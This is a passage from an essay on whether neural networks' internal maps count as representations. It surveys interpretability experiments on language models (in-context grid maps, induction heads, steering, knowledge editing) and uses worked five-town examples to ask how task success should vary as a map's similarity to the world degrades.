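If similarity must explain success, neither R² is enough to show what the network maps. Researchers would have to change the part of the network's state that encodes the ellipse and see whether the predicted orbit changes to match, then do the same for force. If changing the encoding of either quantity had no systematic effect on the predictions, the network would have no map of that quantity in the sense this view requires, however high the R². Researchers could also give a simulated planet a sudden push. A network that fits one ellipse to many past positions should predict badly for a while, because some of those positions would be from before the push, whereas one that works out the force from the last two positions should recover almost at once.

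### Text as a rival target

The question of targets also arises for language models, in another form, because the text they learn from has its own structure. Williams discusses a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, in which a very clever octopus taps an underwater cable between two islands. It learns to imitate one islander's messages to the other from the patterns in them, but it has never come across a coconut. Bender and Koller think that the octopus doesn't understand the word "coconut", and that a model trained only on text is in the same position.

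Williams points out that a match between a model's internal states and the world could be a by-product of a match with text. People use "turquoise" and "navy" in contexts that partly reflect how the colours look, so the statistics of colour words resemble the relations between colours. If a model's states match those statistics, they will also match the relations between colours to some extent, even if only the match with text helps the model to predict words.

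The same applies to places. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) studies static word vectors, which are built from simple patterns of word use and give a word the same list of numbers wherever it appears. Places farther east have vectors closer to those of British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", while places farther west have vectors closer to those of American university and city names such as "Purdue" and "Anaheim". How close a place's vector is to that of a single word correlates with the place's coordinates at up to 0.45 for some words, although none of these words states a coordinate.

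*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) gives a mathematical reason to expect such maps. Simple word-vector models approximately learn the main patterns in a table of *pointwise mutual information*, which measures how much more often two words occur together than they would by chance:

PMI(*x*, *y*) = log[*P*(*x*, *y*) ÷ (*P*(*x*) × *P*(*y*))]

If a continuous quantity such as location determines how often words occur together, a linear probe can recover that quantity from the words' vectors, even if the model has no other source of information about places.

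In the five-town example, suppose that C, D and E each appear in 10 per cent of passages. Any two of them would then appear together in 1 per cent of passages by chance. But C and E share a football club, so they appear together in 4 per cent, and C and D in 2 per cent. With logarithms to base 2, the PMI is 2 for C and E and 1 for C and D. If the other pairs fit the same pattern, the PMI values give the order A, B, C, E, D. The map with D and E swapped then has a correlation of 0.7 with the road but matches the text perfectly, so the swap accurately records how people write about the towns.

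Text doesn't have to be the target just because it is the closer match. A photograph matches the light that reached the camera more closely than it matches the scene, but it is a photograph of the scene. A model could likewise come to represent places through text. On the threshold view, it could represent both text and places if both matches are close enough and something connects it to both. On the graded view, it could represent the text more than the places.

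Applying the other two views requires knowing what training rewarded and what now explains success. As in the example of Poland's capital, a state that repeats a common mistake about geography is performing its function if training rewarded only probable text, but may be wrong if training also rewarded true answers. Williams therefore thinks that a model trained only on text could still represent the world, as long as its match with the world helps explain its success at a task.

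To separate the two targets, researchers need cases where the text and the world disagree. Guam, for example, is a United States territory in the western Pacific, so its longitude is far to the east, but much of the writing about it uses American spelling. If a model's states placed Guam too far west, that would suggest they follow the text. Researchers could then move Guam's state to the correct longitude and ask the model which places are nearby. If its answers became more accurate, the match with geography would matter to how well it does that task, even if the model had learned its map entirely from text.

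## Whether performance falls as the match gets worse

Moving Guam's state to the correct longitude would test one place on a map. The rat experiment that Gładziejewski and Miłkowski imagine would distort a whole map by known amounts and check whether success falls in proportion. Neural networks are easier to experiment on than rats, since researchers can read and overwrite their internal states directly.

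Testing this in a network requires a measure of similarity, a task that might depend on the map, and a way to change the similarity without changing anything else that affects the task. The last is the hardest, since overwriting a state may cause mistakes just by giving later layers values unlike any they received in training.

A control can help rule this out. Suppose a network outputs distances on the five-town road. Swapping the states for D and E moves two states by one unit each and lowers the correlation to 0.7. Reversing the whole map to E, D, C, B, A moves four states by a total of 12 units but leaves every distance the same. If the answers get worse after the swap but not after the reversal, the cause is the loss of similarity, not the size of the disturbance.

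The intervention must also preserve the states' other functions. If the state for D also triggers a stored fact about D, replacing the whole state will cause errors unrelated to the map.

### Maps that form while a model reads

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, studied maps that a language model forms within a single prompt. They placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "sand" and "math", at random on a four-by-four grid. They took a random walk from word to neighbouring word and gave the resulting list to Llama-3.1-8B. In another version, the words formed a ring and the prompt listed random pairs of neighbours. The prompts never described the layout. The model had to predict the next word, and any neighbour of the current word counted as correct.

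The researchers averaged the model's activations over each word's recent occurrences. As the prompt got longer, a two-dimensional plot of these averages took on the shape of the grid or the ring. In an early layer, "apple" and "orange" were close together, but by layer 26 they were on opposite sides of the ring, where the prompt had put them.

To measure the match, Park and colleagues used the *Dirichlet energy*:

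*E* = Σ *A*ᵢⱼ ‖*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ‖²

Here *h*ᵢ is the average state for word *i*, and *A*ᵢⱼ is 1 if words *i* and *j* are neighbours and 0 if they aren't. The energy is low when neighbours have similar states.

For the five towns, counting each pair once, the correct map has an energy of 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4. Swapping D and E raises it to 1 + 1 + 4 + 1 = 7, and swapping C and D instead raises it to 1 + 4 + 1 + 4 = 10. The energy therefore distinguishes the two swapped maps, which have the same distance correlation. But it falls if the whole map shrinks, and it is zero if all five states coincide. Dividing by the same sum taken over all ten pairs, which is 50 here, corrects for scale and gives 0.08, 0.14 and 0.20 for the three maps. Random orders average 0.40. Park and colleagues found that the energy never reached zero in their experiments, and standardising the states gave similar but noisier results.

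They measured accuracy as the total probability the model gave to the current word's neighbours. The energy reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise quickly, so they inferred that the model learns the structure first and then uses it to predict.

Accuracy rises slowly at first and then more steeply once the prompt passes a certain length, which is longer for larger grids. It does not jump at that point, although they call the reorganisation sudden.

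These results do not yet show how accuracy varies with similarity. The energy was already near its minimum when accuracy began to rise sharply, so the model could do badly or well with almost the same map. A longer prompt also gives the model more examples of which words follow which, and those examples could improve the map and the predictions separately.

The choice of measure also matters in another of their experiments, in which they put the days of the week on a ring in a scrambled order. The usual calendar ring remained in the two directions along which the states varied most, and the new ring appeared in the next two. With a long enough prompt, the model still predicted well on the new ring. A distance score over all the directions would have given most weight to the calendar ring, so the score could have been poor even though the model had the map it needed.

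### A cause of the predictions or a by-product

Park and colleagues also moved words around the map. They changed the current word's coordinates along the plot's two or three main directions to match another word's, left the rest of its state unchanged, and checked whether the model's top prediction was a neighbour of that other word.

| Change to the current word's state | Ring | Grid |
|---|---|---|
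| None | 20% | 17% |
| Random vector | 17% | 16% |
| Two coordinates changed | 61% | 57% |
| Three coordinates changed | 77% | 68% |

The coordinates clearly affect the predictions, though Park and colleagues say the coordinates don't fully explain them. However, this intervention moves one word across an otherwise intact map. Each position could also trigger its own list of words, in which case the distances between positions wouldn't matter.

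*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (Arditi, 2026) argues that the model doesn't need the map. Attention heads, the units that make up a model's attention layers, can solve the task by copying. Some heads pass information about each word to the word after it. Others, called induction heads, use this to find earlier occurrences of the current word and predict whatever followed it. If "bird" once followed "apple", the model predicts "bird" the next time it reads "apple". Each word in a random walk is a neighbour of the word before it, so copying always produces a legal move.

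Copying could also produce the map. If a head adds some of the previous word's state to the current word's, each word's average state becomes a blend of its own and its neighbours'. To try this with the five towns, we can give them perpendicular vectors of length 1, which are all equally far apart, and then add to each the average of its neighbours' vectors.

| Steps apart on the road | Squared distance before mixing | Squared distance after mixing |
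|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 or 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 |

One round of mixing produces distances that correlate at 0.93 with those on the road. Arditi did the same with 16 random vectors, and a clear grid appeared. He concludes that the map is a by-product of how the model solves the task.

He then switched off attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B. Without the 32 strongest induction heads, accuracy fell from about 0.90 to 0.40, but the grid was still visible in the plot. Without the 32 heads that most strongly pass on the previous word, accuracy fell to about 0.30 and the grid disappeared. Switching off 32 random heads left accuracy at about 0.85.

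These results show that having the map isn't enough to do the task well. They don't show that the map is unused, because the induction heads might use it. If they do, the model could fail with a perfect map when those heads don't work. Arditi also acknowledges that real heads transform what they copy, and that simple mixing doesn't explain why the grid appears only late in the prompt.

Ransome's *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?* tests whether the model uses its map by removing the three dimensions that contain most of it. This lowered the probability the model gave to valid neighbours from 89.4 to 69.5 per cent, while removing three random dimensions left it at 89.7 per cent. Switching off 32 copying heads reduced the probability to 28 per cent, and removing the map as well reduced it to 20 per cent, close to the chance level of 18.8 per cent. Ransome concludes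 that the map is a significant part, but not all, of how the copying heads help.

The size of the map's contribution is uncertain. Three random dimensions out of 4,096 contain very little of the model's activity, so a fairer control would remove three dimensions that are as active as the map's but don't contain the map. The map's dimensions may also help the model tell words apart, which would make the arrangement look more important than it is. Parts of the map may survive elsewhere in the model's state, so removing these dimensions may understate its importance.

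### Structure that is present but unused

A map could help a model predict the next word but be useless for anything else. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) call a representation "inert" in a given context if it plays no causal role in the model's response, even if researchers can read it from the model's states. They tested three Gemma 3 models and OLMo-2-13b on grids and lines of 16 or 25 words.

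In one condition, the random walk was the start of the model's own reply, so the model only had to continue it. In the other, the walk was in the user's message, followed by a few formatting symbols, and the model had to give the next word in its reply. The maps formed about equally well in both conditions, if anything slightly better when the walk was in the user's message. But the models predicted valid words reliably only when the walk was in their own reply.

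In a harder task, models saw the walk and then examples of a rule, such as pairing each word with the word two steps below it on the grid. They then had to apply the rule to a new word. On the four-by-four grid, models got about 40 per cent right for both one-step and two-step rules. For the one-step rule, picking any word that had appeared next to the given word in the walk would score 33.3 per cent.

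That shortcut doesn't work for the two-step rule, but elimination might. The prompt's six examples used 12 of the 16 words. Apart from the word in the question, three words were left, so a model that picked one of them at random would be right a third of the time. A score of 40 per cent is therefore weak evidence that the models used the map.

The models could often apply the rule when the prompt listed each word's coordinates, and some then scored above 75 per cent on the small grid. Lepori and colleagues conclude that the maps are largely inert. But they also found that the words' states matched the grid less well in the examples than in the walk. Some of the failures may therefore come from a worse map at the point where the model needed it, not from a good map that it did not use. Restoring the states in the examples to their positions from the walk would help to separate these explanations,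 because an improvement in the answers would mean that the worse match was part of the problem.

Lepori and colleagues also tested four reasoning models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which write out intermediate steps before answering. These did better than the smaller models on lines, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. The researchers couldn't inspect the models' internal states, so these results don't show whether the models lacked a map or failed to use one.

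### Changing states by degrees

Removing a map gives at most two points on a curve. In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) varied the strength of an intervention instead. They subtracted Llama-3.1-8B's average state after ring prompts from its average state after grid prompts, then added multiples of the difference to its state at the final word of new ring prompts. In the table, 0 means no change and 1 means the model favours grid moves as strongly as it would after a grid prompt.

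| Strength | Grid-minus-ring vector | Random vector of the same length | Vector from shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | −0.192 | 0.016 | 0.010 |
| 0.5 | 0.042 | 0.000 | −0.001 |
| 1 | 0.087 | 0.001 | −0.002 |
| 2 | 0.180 | 0.003 | −0.003 |
| 5 | 0.449 | 0.019 | −0.006 |

For positive strengths, the effect is almost proportional to the strength of the push. But the strength of a push isn't a degree of similarity. The researchers moved only the last word's state, and adding the same vector to every word's state would have left all the distances between the states unchanged. They also measured a preference between two layouts, not success at a task.

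When Kowalyshyn and colleagues replaced the final word's whole state with one from a grid prompt, the effect reached 0.987 in a late layer. With the new state, the model even favoured grid links that never appeared in the ring prompt. They take this as evidence that the model infers structure as well as copying. But those links almost certainly appeared many times in the 1,400-word grid prompt, so the inserted state could already have contained answers copied from it.

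In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) moved internal states in smaller steps. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, and fitted a smooth curve through its average states for the different answers. Days and months formed loops, while letters and ages formed open curves. Distances along these curves closely matched the differences between the model's usual outputs, with correlations from 0.89 for months to 0.999 for letters and ages. The correlations for straight-line distances ranged from 0.36 to 0.89.

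The researchers then moved the model's state from one answer to another in 50 steps, either along the curve or in a straight line. Along the curve, the most probable answer changed from Monday to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. On the straight line, probability jumped between days that weren't adjacent, and unrelated words sometimes got more probability than any single day.

The route between two states can therefore determine whether behaviour changes gradually or suddenly. *Curveball Steering* (2026) reports a related effect on artificial surfaces with adjustable curvature. Stronger straight-line pushes moved points farther off the surface, and the difference between straight and curved steering grew with the curvature. If an experimenter distorts a map by moving its states in straight lines, success might drop sharply because the states along the way are strange, not because the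 match is worse.

Wurgaft and colleagues measured how natural the model's outputs were, not whether it answered correctly. They also moved states along the fitted curve rather than distorting the map.

### Distorting the map itself

Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, came closer to the imagined experiment. They trained a small transformer on facts about 2,048 numbered items arranged in three different rings. Each fact was that one item lay one to four steps clockwise or anticlockwise from another. After training, the model's internal states also formed rings.

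The researchers then used knowledge editing, which changes a network's weights to overwrite a fact. An edit might replace an item's neighbour with an item farther round the ring. The farther away the new neighbour was, the more the edit distorted the network's internal rings. Nishi and colleagues conclude that this distortion makes the network worse at recalling facts and reasoning. Llama and Mamba models showed similar distortions after edits to facts about days of the week.

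This is evidence that accuracy and the match decline together, but it doesn't establish that one causes the other. A larger edit might damage both the map and the layers that use it. Researchers could test this by making weight changes of the same size that leave the rings intact. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar association in large models, where greater distortion generally goes with less reliable edits and more damage to unrelated facts. It treats a large distortion as a structural risk that doesn't directly imply failure.

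None of these experiments measures success across the full range of similarity with everything else held fixed. A better test could start with the word grid and swap only the map coordinates of two words, then four, then six. At each stage, researchers would measure the distance correlation and ask questions that can't be answered by copying. They would also need to reverse the whole grid, as in the five-town control, to check that moving the states doesn't in itself lower performance.

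### Three possible curves

Such a test could give a curve that stays flat, falls gradually or drops in a step. The five-town example can give all three. Suppose a network works out distances from its map and also stores whether each town has a railway station. We distort the map three times, each time swapping two adjacent states.

| Order of the states | Correlation with the road | Distances exactly right | Distances right to within one unit | Station answers right |
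|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D, E | 1 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 5 of 5 |
| A, B, C, E, D | 0.7 | 4 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 5 of 5 |
| A, C, B, E, D | 0.4 | 4 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 5 of 5 |
| C, A, B, E, D | 0 | 4 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 5 of 5 |

Performance on the station questions stays flat as the match gets worse. When we count only exact distances as correct, performance drops abruptly between 1 and 0.7. When we also accept errors of one unit, it declines gradually. Both distance columns use the same maps and the same answers from the network, so the abrupt drop here comes entirely from how we mark the answers.

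The four views would draw different conclusions from each curve.

| View | Flat | Gradual | Stepped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something else fixes the target | The states may still misrepresent the road | The map becomes less accurate | An inaccurate map stops being useful |
| Representing needs a minimum of similarity | No sign of where the minimum lies | No obvious place for the minimum | One possible place for the minimum |
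| Similarity must explain success | No map, as far as this task goes | A map that gets worse | A map on both sides of the step |
| Representing comes in degrees | A better match makes no difference to this task | Compatible with degrees of representing | Compatible if use and accuracy have separate scores |

A flat curve is the most informative result for the view that similarity must explain success, but only for the task and range of distortions the researchers tested. The same map is unused for questions about stations but essential for questions about distances. A flat curve could also mean that the network has a second copy of the map and uses it when the first is damaged.

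A gradual decline in performance supports the view that a map's accuracy comes in degrees, but not the view that its status as a representation does, because someone who thinks all these maps are equally representations of the road would predict the same decline.

### What a sharp step would show

A step in performance need not mark the point where the states stop being a map, even though it is the result that seems to support a minimum most strongly. In the table, the network still uses its map below the step, since all ten of its answers agree with the map at every stage. With the order C, A, B, E, D, for example, its answer for the distance between C and D is four units, which is wrong about the road but is what the map implies. An experimenter should therefore count how many answers agree with the map as well as how many are correct.

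A sudden drop in performance can also come from how a model chooses its output. Suppose there are two possible answers, and the probability of the correct one falls smoothly from 55 to 45 per cent as the map gets worse. If the model always gives the more probable answer, it switches from right to wrong at 50 per cent, even though neither the map nor the way the model uses it changed suddenly.

A more interesting step would appear if the network stopped using the map altogether. For instance, its later layers might compare the map's predictions with landmarks and stop using the map after three failures. Once the match was poor enough to cause this, small changes to the arrangement would no longer affect the answers. But a large enough improvement would bring the map back into use and make the answers better, so by Woodward's definition similarity would still be causally relevant to success.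 An engineer could also move the step without changing the map, by raising the limit from three failures to five.
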